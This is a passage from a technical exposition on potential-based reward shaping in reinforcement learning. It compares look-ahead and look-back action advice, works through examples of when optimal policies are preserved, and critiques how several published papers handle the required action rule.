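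This failure differs from the one in the bicycle experiment, where the unwanted behaviour did well on the shaped reward. At the fork, the plain learner collects a total shaped reward of 0.5 when 1 was available, so it does poorly on both the shaped reward and the task.

The error can also spread to states where the designer has given no advice. Suppose the start state has a second action, "stop", which gives a reward of 0.7 and ends the episode. Going to the fork is worth 1 to an agent that will take the good exit, but only 0.5 to one that will take the poor exit. The plain learner will take the poor exit, so it correctly values "go" at 0.5 and stops, although "go" is the optimal first move. This happens even though both potentials in the start state are zero and the action-gap condition holds there.

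Behboudian and colleagues later proved that a 2015 method that learns its potentials during training has a similar effect. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the method preserves the best first action of a trajectory, but later actions may be suboptimal for the original task.

### A collapse on the cart-pole task

One published result may show the plain rule causing this kind of harm. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The reward penalised a fall and was zero otherwise, and an episode ended when the pole fell or had stayed up for 10,000 steps. The hint was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, which they expressed as an advice reward of 0.1 for a push that matched the lean and 0 for one that did not.

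The study's "myopic" arm, described there as the version closest to the 2003 framework, used this advice reward directly as the action potential in the look-ahead formula. With γ = 0.8, its agents kept the pole up for an average of 80.1 steps in the last tenth of training, over 50 runs. Agents without advice averaged 5,114.7 steps at the same γ, which was their best setting. At γ = 0.99, the best setting for the myopic arm, its average rose to 8,618.4 steps, well above the unadvised agents' best.

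It is unclear whether the action rule caused the collapse. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that all the agents used Sarsa(λ) with ε-greedy exploration, but do not state whether the greedy choices in the myopic arm included the potential. They give the biased greedy rule and note that it reduces to the plain rule when the potentials start at zero. This is true of the method they proposed, but not of the myopic arm, whose potentials were 0.1 for recommended pushes from the beginning. If they used the plain rule in every arm, it was the wrong rule for the myopic one.

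In that case the action-gap condition could explain the sensitivity to γ, though the following calculation is not in the paper. The potential favours the recommended push by 0.1 whatever γ is, while the discounted penalty for a distant fall shrinks as γ gets smaller. Suppose that the penalty for a fall is 1 (the paper does not give its size) and that one more push the wrong way would make the pole fall n steps later, while the recommended push would keep it up. The action gap is then γⁿ, which drops below 0.1 once n reaches 11 at γ = 0.8, but not until n reaches 230 at γ = 0.99.

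A plain learner with γ = 0.8 would thus prefer the wrong push until the fall was at most ten steps away. Recovery may be difficult by then, especially for an agent that moves at random one time in ten. With γ = 0.99, the learner would start following the hint much earlier. This calculation is greatly simplified, since real falls depend on many pushes and these agents used an approximate value function, but it produces a difference in the right direction.

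There may also have been other causes. In the same study, agents with a state potential based on the pole's angle needed no correction to their action rule, yet they averaged 3,744.6 steps at γ = 0.8, fewer than the unadvised agents. A low discount factor can evidently hurt a shaped learner even when its action rule is correct. No other arm's average fell close to 80 steps, though. Rerunning the myopic arm with each of the two action rules would show whether the action rule was the cause.

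### How the condition gets lost

Summaries can easily omit the requirement to change the action rule. In *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, Murphy (2025) first presents state potentials and explains that they change the sum of rewards only by a constant. The December 2025 version then calls the look-ahead formula "also valid (and more expressive)" and credits it to a 2019 paper, but does not mention the action rule. The explanation about a constant does not apply to look-ahead advice, because its total depends on the agent's first action. A reader who used the formula as presented there in an ordinary Q-learning program would get the agent that takes the poor exit.

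Sami, Otrok and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Shaping Using Convolutional Neural Network*, built look-ahead advice into a much larger system. Their network takes images from the task and outputs one potential for each action. They train it to predict how likely a state and action are to belong to an optimal trajectory. They then use the look-ahead formula to add these potentials to the reward, and train an actor-critic learner, which adjusts its action probabilities directly, on the shaped reward. No step in their algorithm adds Φ back to compensate. Yet the first limitation they list for earlier shaping methods is changing the optimal policy, and they present the potential-based form as the way to avoid it.

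One feature of their design softens the effect. The learner uses a weighted average of the Q-value without advice and the Q-value with advice. Writing w for the weight on the first, and assuming that both values are accurate for the current policy, the average is

wQ(s,a) + (1 − w)[Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)] = Q(s,a) − (1 − w)Φ(s,a).

This rearrangement, which is not in the paper, shows that the weighting scales the potentials down. In the paper's experiments on Atari games, w was 0.9, so only a tenth of each potential counts against the recommended action. For two of the simulated robots, w was 0.6, so four tenths counts.

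The system beat PPO, a standard actor-critic method without shaping, on 13 or 14 of 20 Atari games (the paper reports both figures) and on all four robot tasks. Higher scores after a fixed amount of training are evidence about how fast the system learns and how good its policies are, but they cannot show that the best policy under the modified values is still the best policy for the game. The uncorrected potentials are one of several possible reasons the system did worse than PPO on games such as Venture and Qbert.

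Other authors have kept the condition. Behboudian and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both give the biased greedy rule with the look-ahead formula. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) state explicitly in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that the potential "must be added back to the Q-value during policy training".

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues then prove a more general result that covers the 2003 condition and other ways of keeping shaping safe. A shaping reward preserves the optimal policies if the expected value of what is left after terms cancel along a path does not depend on the agent's current action. Look-ahead advice leaves −Φ(s,a), which depends on that action, so it does not meet this condition unless the agent compensates.

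The action-gap condition is looser because it lets the leftover vary between actions, as long as it varies by less than the difference in the actions' true values. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge this in passing in the longer version of the work, where they remark that the old and new Q-values need only share their maximising actions. The advantage of their own test is that a designer can apply it without knowing any Q-values.

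### Rewards that depend on actions but do not cancel

A separate result, from research on language models, appears to rule out action potentials altogether. In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, with extra guidance from a larger "teacher" model. They treat each word fragment the model produces as an action and reward the change in the teacher's estimate of the state's value from one fragment to the next. This is ordinary shaping with a state potential and γ = 1.

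They also prove that "action-based shaping" breaks policy invariance. The rewards in that proof are the teacher's Q-value for the chosen fragment and the logarithm of that fragment's probability. The agent receives Φ(s,a) itself, with no offsetting term from the neighbouring step, so the shaping rewards don't cancel along the path.

At the fork, a bare bonus has the opposite effect to look-ahead advice under the plain rule. A bonus of 1 for the good exit raises its value from 1 to 2, against 0.5 for the poor exit, and the agent still chooses correctly. The same bonus for the poor exit raises its value from 0.5 to 1.5, against 1 for the good exit, so the bad advice makes the agent choose wrongly.

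The 2003 change to the action rule would not fix this. Subtracting the bonus at the fork would restore the right choice there, but the bonus also raises the value of every earlier action that leads to the fork. Suppose that in the start state "stop" gives a reward of 1.5 and "go", which leads to the fork, has a true value of 1, so stopping is better. With a bonus of 1 on the good exit, "go" appears to have a value of 2, and there is no bonus in the start state to subtract. Look-ahead advice with the biased greedy rule gives "go" its correct value of 1.

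Kwon and colleagues compared six extra rewards, none of which was a difference of action potentials. Two depended on the action and four only on the state. The preferred response received the higher reward in about 18% of test pairs with the action-based rewards and in 29% to 30% with the state-based ones. When another language model graded the trained models' answers, the two groups overlapped, with the action-based rewards scoring 3.43 and 3.61 and the state-based ones between 3.45 and 3.97.

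## Look-back advice and the conditions under which it is neutral

Look-back advice leaves the agent's action rule alone. The agent receives the potential of each action as it takes it, and loses the same amount, adjusted for discounting, one step later. For taking action a in state s, the shaping reward is

F = Φ(s,a) − γ⁻¹Φ(previous state, previous action).

At the first step of an episode there is no previous pair, and the subtracted term is zero. The agent knows both pairs as soon as it acts, but it can't compute a look-ahead reward until it has chosen the next action. *RUDDER* (2018), which presents a method for moving delayed rewards to earlier steps, calls look-ahead advice non-causal for this reason.

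### A bonus now and a deduction one step later

In the mountain car example with γ = 0.9, suppose following the hint has potential 1 and ignoring it has potential 0. If the car follows the hint, ignores it and follows it again, the look-back rewards are 1, −1.11 and 1. Discounted to the start, they are 1, −1 and 0.81. Each deduction comes one step after its bonus, so the return multiplies it by an extra γ, which the factor γ⁻¹ cancels. The final 0.81 remains because the episode ends before the matching deduction is applied. Removing it requires a separate correction, described at the end of this section. Until then, we assume that the last action of an episode has potential zero.

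Now consider the return from some step t in the middle of an episode. The bonus Φ(s_t,a_t) disappears when its deduction arrives at the next step, and the same happens to every later bonus. Only the deduction for the action before step t remains:

total advice from step t = −γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

When the agent chooses a_t, the previous pair is already fixed, so the deduction is the same for every action. With look-ahead advice, the remainder was −Φ(s,a), which depends on the action being considered, so the agent had to add Φ(s,a) back.

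### What the 2003 paper claimed

An agent normally stores one value for each state-action pair and keeps no record of how it reached the state. Its visits to s follow different previous pairs, so the complete returns it collects there contain different deductions. On average,

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ⁻¹ E[Φ(previous pair) | s],

where E[… | s] is the average over the agent's visits to s. If the policy looks only at the current state, the previous pair has no bearing on which action comes next, and the average is the same for all actions. Wiewiora and colleagues concluded that greedy, ε-greedy and softmax rules need no change, as with state potentials. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the same averaging argument for policy-gradient methods.

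In 2003, Wiewiora and colleagues restricted look-back advice to on-policy learning. The average deduction depends on the agent's past behavior, so it is not obvious how to interpret it when a learner evaluates one policy while following another. They also had no proof that a learner with look-back advice converges to an optimal policy, though their tabular experiments were consistent with convergence.

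A proof is difficult partly because the agent's behavior changes during training. Suppose γ = 1, the step size is 1, and in some state action x is truly worth 1 and action y 0.8. The agent arrives through a state-action pair with potential 1, tries x and records 1 − 1 = 0. Later it arrives through a pair with potential 0, tries y and records 0.8. It now prefers y until it tries x again. Continued exploration corrects this kind of error, but it does not correct a second, worse kind.

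### Two routes into one state

The averaging argument above applies to complete returns. Sarsa and Q-learning bootstrap, so the deduction can end up in the wrong value estimate. The calculations in the rest of this section, including the next example, come from the definitions and not from a published paper, except where a source is named.

In the start state, the agent chooses between a₁, with reward 0 and potential 1, and a₂, with reward 0.5 and potential 0. Both lead to a hall, where the only action, "leave", has reward 0 and potential 0 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 1. The better action is a₂, so the designer has recommended the wrong one.

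| First action | Reward plus advice, first step | Reward plus advice, second step | Complete return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that learns from complete returns gets 0 and 0.5, the true values, and picks a₂.

One-step Sarsa has a single estimate for "leave", whichever way the agent came in. Let p be the share of visits to the hall that arrive by a₁. Those visits bring −1 and the others bring 0, so the estimate settles at −p. The values in the start state are then

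Q(a₁) = 1 − p and Q(a₂) = 0.5 − p.

For every p, the agent values a₁ 0.5 more than a₂. If it mostly takes a₁ but sometimes explores, so that p is 0.95, the values are 0.05 for a₁ and −0.45 for a₂. If it mostly takes a₂, so that p is 0.05, they are 0.95 and 0.45. The deduction that should apply only to a₁ applies equally to both actions, so a₁ keeps its bonus. Q-learning gives the same values because the hall has only one action to maximise over.

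So on-policy learning is not enough to make look-back advice neutral. For a table-based learner with a fixed policy, one-step Sarsa's value for a in s is off by

Φ(s,a) − the average potential of the pairs that lead into the next state,

plus the discounted errors of the same kind from later steps, apart from an amount that is the same for every action in s. (If the next state is random, one also averages over next states.) The error vanishes when only one pair leads into each state, or when all the pairs leading into it have the same potential.

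Neither is typical. In a corridor with the goal at the right-hand end, the agent can enter most cells from both sides. Suppose the designer wrongly gives every step to the left a potential of 1, but the agent has nonetheless learned to walk right, with an occasional exploratory step to the left. Such a step earns a bonus of 1. The agent almost always enters the resulting cell by walking right, so the learned values there include hardly any deduction. Stepping left therefore keeps nearly its whole bonus, which is much larger than an action gap of 0.016, as on the grid in the previous section.

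This bias has the opposite sign to that of look-ahead advice under the plain greedy rule, where recommending an action counted against it. Look-back advice favours the recommended action, so correct advice widens the right action's lead and wrong advice can make the learner permanently prefer the wrong action. Deliberately bad advice is therefore a good test for look-back advice, although it failed to expose the faulty look-ahead program at the fork. The bias also makes the agreement in the 2003 experiments weaker evidence than it seems, because a table-based learner will find the right policy if the advice is sound or if its errors happen to be smaller than the action gaps.

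### How the trace parameter changes the result

Eligibility traces pass part of each later correction directly back to earlier pairs, so they return part of the deduction to the action that earned the bonus. In the example, Sarsa(λ) values a₁ at its first reward of 1, plus the shared estimate −p with weight 1 − λ, plus the actual second reward of −1 with weight λ. This gives

Q(a₁) = 1 − (1 − λ)p − λ = (1 − λ)(1 − p),

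Q(a₂) = 0.5 − (1 − λ)p.

The lead of a₁ is 0.5 − λ. With p = 0.5, as when the agent chooses at random, the values are:

| λ | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₁ |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | a₁ |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 | a₂ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a table-based learner with a fixed policy converges to the same values for every λ, which affects only how it reaches them. Here λ changes the final values, and even which action has the highest value, because the reward depends on something the state doesn't include.

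Wiewiora and colleagues noticed that look-back advice has less effect as λ approaches 1, and proposed multiplying it by 1/(1 − λ) to compensate. In the example, the effect fades because the potential of a₁ shifts the comparison by 1 − λ, which falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0 at λ = 1. At λ = 1 the bonus and its deduction enter the same return and cancel, so the advice is neutral because it has no influence on the choice.

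The same arithmetic applies to the proposed scaling. At λ = 0.9, the original potential leaves a₂ correctly ahead by 0.4. Scaling multiplies the potential by 10, which raises its net effect from 0.1 back to 1 and puts a₁ ahead by 0.5 again. Scaling gives a₁ the same lead for any λ below 1. In this example, the lasting influence of the advice is also its bias, so restoring one restores the other. A designer who trusts the advice might accept that, but should not expect policy invariance.

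### Would adding the potential back help?

Published accounts differ on whether look-back advice needs a special action rule. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping methods that change during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) treats both forms of advice together and requires them to modify action selection instead of the reward. Xiao and colleagues give the rule for look-ahead advice, then say only that the optimal policy under look-back advice "can be recovered similarly".

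If "similarly" means adding Φ(s,a) to the learned values, it is wrong. In the example, complete returns give the correct values of 0 for a₁ and 0.5 for a₂. Adding the potentials changes these to 1 and 0.5, so the agent picks a₁. One-step Sarsa already favours a₁, and the addition widens its lead, giving 2 − p for a₁ and 0.5 − p for a₂. What happens in the hall gives some support to Bahrpeyma's caution about using look-back advice with an unmodified learner, but the biased greedy rule does not fix the problem.

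The general theorem of Forbes and colleagues supports the 2003 account of complete returns, because its potential may depend on anything in the agent's history. Look-back advice meets the theorem's condition if we define a new potential at each step as γ⁻¹ times the original potential of the previous state-action pair. The shaping reward is then the discounted change in the new potential, whose value before the agent acts cannot depend on the action. Forbes and colleagues do not work out this case, and a footnote in their paper describes the look-back form as nonstandard because its reward takes two actions as arguments.

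*RUDDER* reaches a compatible result by a different argument. It shows that two decision processes have the same optimal policies if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both, and it lists look-back advice as a special case. Both theorems are about returns, but one-step Sarsa in the hall merges the two arrivals into one number, so it does not estimate the return that follows a particular arrival. Neither theorem rules out the resulting error.

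### Recording the previous pair in the state

The remedy is to stop merging them. Let the state include the previous pair as well as the current situation s, so that the agent can tell an arrival by a₁ from an arrival by a₂. Give this enlarged state the state potential

γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair).

When the agent takes a in s, the pair (s,a) becomes the previous pair of the next enlarged state. The ordinary shaping reward for this potential is

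γ × γ⁻¹Φ(s,a) − γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair) = Φ(s,a) − γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair).

This is exactly look-back advice. In the enlarged state space it is ordinary potential-based shaping, so the 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues applies without further proof. The learned values are Q(s,a) − γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair). The subtracted term depends only on the enlarged state, so it is the same for every action in that state.

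In the example, the hall becomes two states. "Leave" is worth −1 after a₁ and 0 after a₂, so one-step Sarsa learns 1 − 1 = 0 for a₁ and 0.5 for a₂. The trace parameter no longer affects the final values. The learner also doesn't have to be on-policy, because the reward is now a fixed function of state, action and next state, and Q-learning has its usual guarantee. A program that replays stored experiences can store the look-back reward with them, whereas look-ahead advice had to be recomputed at each update.

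*RUDDER* proves that adding extra information of this sort to the state leaves the optimal Q-values and policies unchanged. During training the agent may act differently in the same situation depending on how it got there, but once its values are correct, every action it prefers is optimal in the original task.

Bahrpeyma explains when this type of argument is valid. A potential may depend on a compact summary that evolves as a Markov chain, meaning that its next value depends only on its present one. The previous pair, together with the current state, qualifies. A potential that depends on the learner's own parameters is much harder to handle, because the enlarged state then has to contain the learner. Bahrpeyma also warns against confusing invariance over an enlarged process with invariance over the original states. In look-back advice, the guarantee applies to an agent whose estimates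 distinguish the previous pairs, but not to one that receives the same rewards and ignores those pairs.

The reward depends on the previous state-action pair only through its potential, so the agent can record that number instead of the pair itself. The mountain car hint has potentials of 0 and 1, so one extra bit in the state is enough. If the potential has many distinct values, the agent has to learn about each situation separately for each recorded value.

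One might hope to avoid even this by keeping the original table and letting the program subtract the known term γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair) whenever it reads a value. Sarsa's error would then be

r + Φ(s,a) − γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair) + γ[Q(s′,a′) − γ⁻¹Φ(s,a)] − [Q(s,a) − γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair)],

which reduces to r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a). All the potentials have gone, and the agent learns exactly as it would without advice. The advice has an effect in the enlarged table only because the agent does not yet know about the deductions and has to learn them separately.

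By Wiewiora's equivalence between state potentials and initial values, look-back advice acts like higher starting values in the enlarged states that follow a recommended action. It doesn't favour the recommended action in the agent's first decision, because the shift is the same for all the actions available there. The agent has to try the action once before an update moves its value towards r + Φ(s,a). The extra value then fades as the agent learns about the deduction in the next state. Look-ahead advice with the biased greedy rule, by contrast, can influence the first choice.

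### When the state already contains the history

In some tasks the designer doesn't have to enlarge the state. Researchers training language models often treat each word fragment, or token, as an action, as Kwon and colleagues did. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the state as the prompt and all the tokens generated so far, and each action appends a token to it. The last token in the state is the previous action, and the text before it is the previous state, so only one state-action pair leads into each state. Look-back advice is then automatically a shaping reward with a state potential, and a bonus for choosing a particular token comes with the standard guarantee, provided that this reasoning is correct.

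The same holds for agents that act over several turns, for example by calling software tools, and keep a full record. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that shaping with any bounded potential on the history before each action leaves the set of best actions unchanged. This covers look-back potentials, since the history includes the action just taken. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly argues that potentials that depend on the sequence of states visited leave the best action unchanged, because they do not depend on the action the agent is about to take.

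*Agentic In-Context Learning* states that the discount factor in the shaping reward must match the one in the return. This condition is easy to violate in this setting because language-model training often uses γ = 1. If a programmer keeps a factor of 0.9 in the look-back formula, a bonus of 1 for a recommended action leads to a deduction of 1.11 one step later, so each recommended action lowers the agent's return by 0.11.

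The guarantee also assumes that the value estimate uses the history. Many systems shorten or summarise a long record before passing it to the model. If two records with different previous actions become the same summary, the estimate treats them as one, as it did with the two arrivals in the hall. A neural network that reads the full text may nearly do the same, at least early in training, if it gives similar values to texts that differ only in their last token.

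### The last action of an episode

Everything so far has assumed that each bonus is later deducted, but when an action ends the episode, there is no next step at which to deduct its bonus. In the fork example, let the good exit have a reward of 1 and the poor exit 0.5. If the designer gives the poor exit a potential of 1 and everything else 0, the poor exit earns a look-back reward of 1, so the agent receives 1.5 in total for the poor exit and only 1 for the good one. Using complete returns does not help, because the return itself lacks the deduction. Recording the previous pair does not help either, unless the program also sets the potential of the terminal state to zero.

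If the episode had continued for one more step, the deduction would have been γ⁻¹Φ(s,a), and discounting would have reduced it to Φ(s,a). The program can subtract that amount at once, which leaves

final shaping reward = −γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair).

This is the same as giving the last action potential zero. The exits at the fork are then worth 1 and 0.5, as they should be. In the mountain car episode at the start of this section, the leftover 0.81 disappears. The program should make the correction after the environment responds, because the same action may end one episode and not another. If the episode continues, the action keeps its ordinary potential and the deduction follows as usual.

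In the enlarged state space, this is Grześ's rule that terminal states must have potential zero. A programmer using look-back advice may overlook the rule because Φ is defined on actions and the agent takes none after the end, so the potential function may show no terminal state. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out a similar gap in an earlier proof by Devlin and Kudenko, which extended the theory to potentials that change over time but omitted episodic tasks.

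*RUDDER* adds a new initial state and a new final state to each episode, where the potentials can be zero. Alternatively, it subtracts the constant (Φ(first pair) − γᵀΦ(last pair)) / (1 − γᵀ) from every potential, where T is the length of the sequence. This alternative is less useful for episodes of finite length. The number depends on the first and last actions, so a designer could not fix it in advance, and at γ = 1 the denominator is zero.

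Forbes and colleagues give a correction for a much wider class of shaping rewards, those that do not depend on future actions. The agent receives the shaping rewards as usual until the last step, when it instead receives the negative of their sum so far, adjusted for discounting. For look-back advice, this sum cancels to a single term, and the final shaping reward is −γ⁻¹Φ(previous pair), as above.

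## The 2003 experiments comparing the two forms of advice

Wiewiora and colleagues compared the two forms of advice on a small grid and then tried look-back advice on mountain car. The grid came from the 1999 paper on state potentials and has 10 × 10 cells. As Klassen describes the original, the start and the goal are in opposite corners and there is no discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the best policy reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, and it goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. The learner was one-step Sarsa with a step size of 0.02, a random action one time in ten, and a table of Q-values that started at zero.

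### Three potentials

The optimal Q-value of an action is the value of the state plus the action's advantage. The value of the state is the optimal Q-value of its best action, so the advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The advantage is therefore the action gap with a minus sign. Wiewiora and colleagues tested one potential for each part and a third that combined them.

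State-value advice gives every action in a state the same potential, an estimate of that state's value. Advantage advice gives −1 to down and left and 0 to up and right, since the goal lies up and to the right. The third potential is the sum of the two, which makes it a rough estimate of the optimal Q-value. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* later distinguished only between "uniform" advice, which is the same for all actions in a state, and "nonuniform" advice, which is not. Advantage advice and the sum are both nonuniform, although look-ahead advice produced very different results with them on the grid.

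The state-value potential needs a check of its sign. Away from the walls, random slips cancel out on average, so an attempt to move towards the goal brings the agent 0.8 cells closer. From a distance of d cells, counted along rows and columns, the trip takes about d/0.8 steps at −1 each. The potential should therefore be

Φ(s) = −d/0.8,

which is −22.5 at the start, 18 cells from the goal. The 2003 text seems to give it without the minus sign. Klassen's slides on the 1999 grid have the minus sign, and the results also point to a misprint. With a positive potential, a step away from the goal would earn −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 and a step towards it −1 − 1.25 = −2.25. Look-ahead advice could hardly have done well with such a potential early in training, and it did do well. The calculations below use the negative version. They follow from the set-up of the experiment and are not in the paper, except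 where a source is named.

### Look-ahead advice and the untried actions

With state-value advice, look-ahead did better than look-back. Look-ahead is then ordinary shaping with a state potential, and the advised reward is immediately higher for good moves than for bad ones. In the middle of the grid, a good move (up or right) earns −1 + 1 = 0 on average and a bad move (down or left) earns −1 − 1 = −2.

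With advantage advice, the look-ahead agent started on an optimal policy and later abandoned it. The good start comes from the biased greedy rule. All learned values are zero at first, so up and right score 0, down and left score −1, and the agent heads for the goal. (In the top row, up only leads into the wall, and the potential does not separate it from right, so the policy there depends on how the program breaks ties.)

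Wiewiora and colleagues attribute the later decline to the starting values. Every true value on this grid is negative. As the agent repeats good moves, their estimates fall towards the true values, while the estimates for actions it has hardly tried stay near zero. Eventually a bad move it has hardly tried scores higher than a well-tried good one, even with the potential of −1 counted against the bad move.

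Early in training the error on a good move is about −1, so each try lowers its estimate by about 0.02. After about fifty tries each, up and right both score about −1, level with down and left. By then the agent has been in the cell about a hundred times but has tried down only two or three times, because each random action comes up once in forty steps. Soon afterwards it switches to the bad moves. The estimates in the start cell must fall by more than 20 points, which takes over a thousand tries of each action at this rate, so the good moves lose their advantage of 1 early in the fall.

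The guarantee for look-ahead advice still holds, because an agent with accurate values would return to the good moves. Since the advice is equivalent to initializing the value table, this agent behaves like one whose table starts at 0 for good moves and −1 for bad ones, and nearly all of these numbers are far above the true values. Wiewiora had pointed out that such optimistic initial values help an agent find a goal. Here the agent already had a good policy, and the optimistic values led it to try the actions that the designer had advised against.

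### Look-back advice and the late reward

Look-back advice did well with advantage advice. The agent starts with no preference among actions, but it receives each action's potential when it takes that action. A good move earns −1 and a bad move −2, so the estimates begin to differ once the agent has tried both.

Look-back advice performed poorly at first when it used state values. Wiewiora and colleagues explain that the reward for progress arrives one action late. Without discounting, the shaping reward is Φ(s) − Φ(previous state), the change in potential from the previous move. If the agent steps towards the goal and then away from it, the step away earns the bonus of 1.25. One-step Sarsa adds that bonus to the estimate for the step away, even though the step towards the goal produced it.

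The delay may do harm beyond the start, because one-step Sarsa merges the different ways of arriving in a state, as it did in the hall. Once the agent has learned to head for the goal, with one action in ten still random, it gets 0.72 cells closer per step on average. The average shaping reward is then 0.72 × 1.25 = 0.9, and adding the −1 for the step gives about −0.1, whatever the agent does next. The penalty for a detour therefore seems to be only about a tenth of its real size. This rough figure ignores the walls, but it suggests that the right policy would depend on small differences between noisy estimates even late in training.

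Both forms of advice did well with the sum of the two potentials. The table shows how this fits with the other results by giving the average amount by which the first update favours a good move over a bad one. The calculation is for a cell in the middle of the grid, and it assumes that the agent makes good moves before and after the one in question and that the learned values in the next state are still zero. The look-ahead column includes the potential that the biased greedy rule adds.

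| Potential | Look-ahead | Look-back |
|---|---|---|
| State-value | 2 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 |

The two zeros correspond to the two combinations that had difficulty. For look-ahead with advantage advice, a bad move earns −1 + 1 = 0, and the action rule then deducts 1, leaving −1, the same as for a good move. The advice gives the good move its initial lead, and the updates add nothing to it. With the sum, look-ahead gets useful updates from the state-value part, and look-back gets them from the advantage part.

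### Mountain car

For the second test, Wiewiora and colleagues used the hint about accelerating in the direction of motion. They set Φ to −1 for accelerating against the current velocity and to 0 otherwise. This is advantage advice, which they gave in the look-back form. Over 20 runs, the advice cut the time the agent needed in early learning by 75%.

The best setting of the trace parameter λ also changed, from 0.9 without advice to 0.2 with it. One possible reason is that an agent without advice learns whether its actions were good only at the end of an episode, and a high λ quickly applies that outcome to earlier actions. An agent that gets feedback on each action needs this less. But look-back advice also has less influence as λ rises, so a low λ may have worked best because it preserved more of the advice's effect. Comparing learning speeds cannot show which explanation is right.

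A state potential can also work on this task, although it cannot express the hint directly. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as a state potential for a neural-network version of Q-learning, with a reward of −1 per step. They tried adding different constants to the potential, which, with discounting, shifts the reward of every step except the last. The agent solved the task reliably only with the unshifted potential and with a shift that cancelled the −1 per step. The second gave the best policies.

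### The rule for choosing a form

Wiewiora and colleagues conclude that look-ahead advice suits a potential that mainly expresses how good states are, and look-back advice suits one that mainly ranks the actions within a state. In a later experiment that fits this rule, Xiao and colleagues gave a similar hint to an actor-critic learner on a version of mountain car with continuous actions. The learner learned to reach the goal in all ten trials with look-back advice but in only four with look-ahead advice.

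The argument against using look-ahead with advantage advice depends on how the starting values compare with the true ones, which the rule does not account for. Suppose the same grid gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 for every other step. No true value would be negative, and the score of a good move would start at 0 and never fall as low as −1. The agent would choose good moves from its first step and try the others only at random. Look-ahead would then suit this advice better than look-back, because a look-back agent has to try the actions before it can tell them apart.

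Müller and Kudenko's work on state potentials supports this reading. They propose that the first update should raise an estimate above its starting value after a move to a higher potential, and lower it after any other move. State-value advice on the 2003 grid meets this criterion, because a step forward gives −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, a bump into the wall gives −1 and a step back gives −2.25. Klassen reports that the 1999 experiments also used this potential at half its size. A step forward then gives −0.375, so after one try even good moves have lower estimates than actions the agent has not tried.

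On their own grid, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, Müller and Kudenko found that the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when they shifted the potential to match both the step reward and the starting values. Even with this shift, some runs failed. The shift made the potentials strongly negative, so the agent received a large positive reward on the last step of any episode that ran out of time, and it learned to return to where this had happened.

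On the 2003 grid, adding a constant to the potential would change nothing until the last step, because without discounting the constant cancels out of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The designer needs a potential that follows the true values from cell to cell to bring the starting values in line. State-value advice does this, which is why adding it to the advantage advice solved the look-ahead agent's problem.

### Advice that was never misleading

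All the potentials in these experiments were helpful. The mountain car hint is right most of the time, although a car rolling backwards up the slope may already be high enough to reach the goal and would then do better to turn round early. The experiments therefore show how quickly an agent benefits from good advice in each form, but they do not test policy invariance, which matters most when the advice is bad.

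The grid was also unlikely to expose a failure. A bad move in the middle of the grid adds about two steps, so the action gap is about 2, while the advantage potentials differ by only 1. Even if a programmer had forgotten the biased greedy rule, a look-ahead agent with accurate values would still have preferred the good moves there. Reversing the advantage advice, with −1 for up and right, would also have been a weak test, because in look-back form its bias could remove only about half of the gap. To expose a failure in the middle of the grid, the designer would have needed potentials that favored the wrong moves by clearly more than 2. Behboudian and colleagues tested misleading advice in 2020, but on a different grid and with newer methods.

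## Advice in policy-gradient and actor-critic learning

The agents so far have learned Q-values and chosen actions by comparing those values. A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, so it has no greedy step in which to add Φ. Xiao and colleagues adapted both forms of advice to such learners in 2019. Unless a source is named, the numerical examples and derivations below come from the definitions, not from a published paper.

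### How actor and critic learn

The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in a state and has adjustable parameters θ. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, plays a whole episode and then makes one correction for each step t:

θ ← θ + α G_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t).

Here G_t is the return from step t onwards, and the gradient ∇log π(a_t|s_t) is the direction of change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. The update raises an action's probability more when a high return follows it than when a low return does.

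Suppose the agent at the fork takes the good exit, worth 1, with probability p, and otherwise takes the poor exit, worth 0.5. A single parameter θ sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Taking the good exit moves θ by α × 1 × (1 − p), and taking the poor exit moves it by −α × 0.5 × p. At p = 0.5, these moves are +0.5α and −0.25α. They are equally likely, so θ rises by 0.125α on average and the good exit becomes more probable.

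Subtracting a baseline, a number that depends only on the state, from the returns does not change this average. With a baseline of 0.75, the two returns become 0.25 and −0.25, and both moves equal the average of +0.125α, with no noise.

An actor-critic method has two learned parts. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the return the agent can expect from state s under its current policy. After each step the critic computes

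δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

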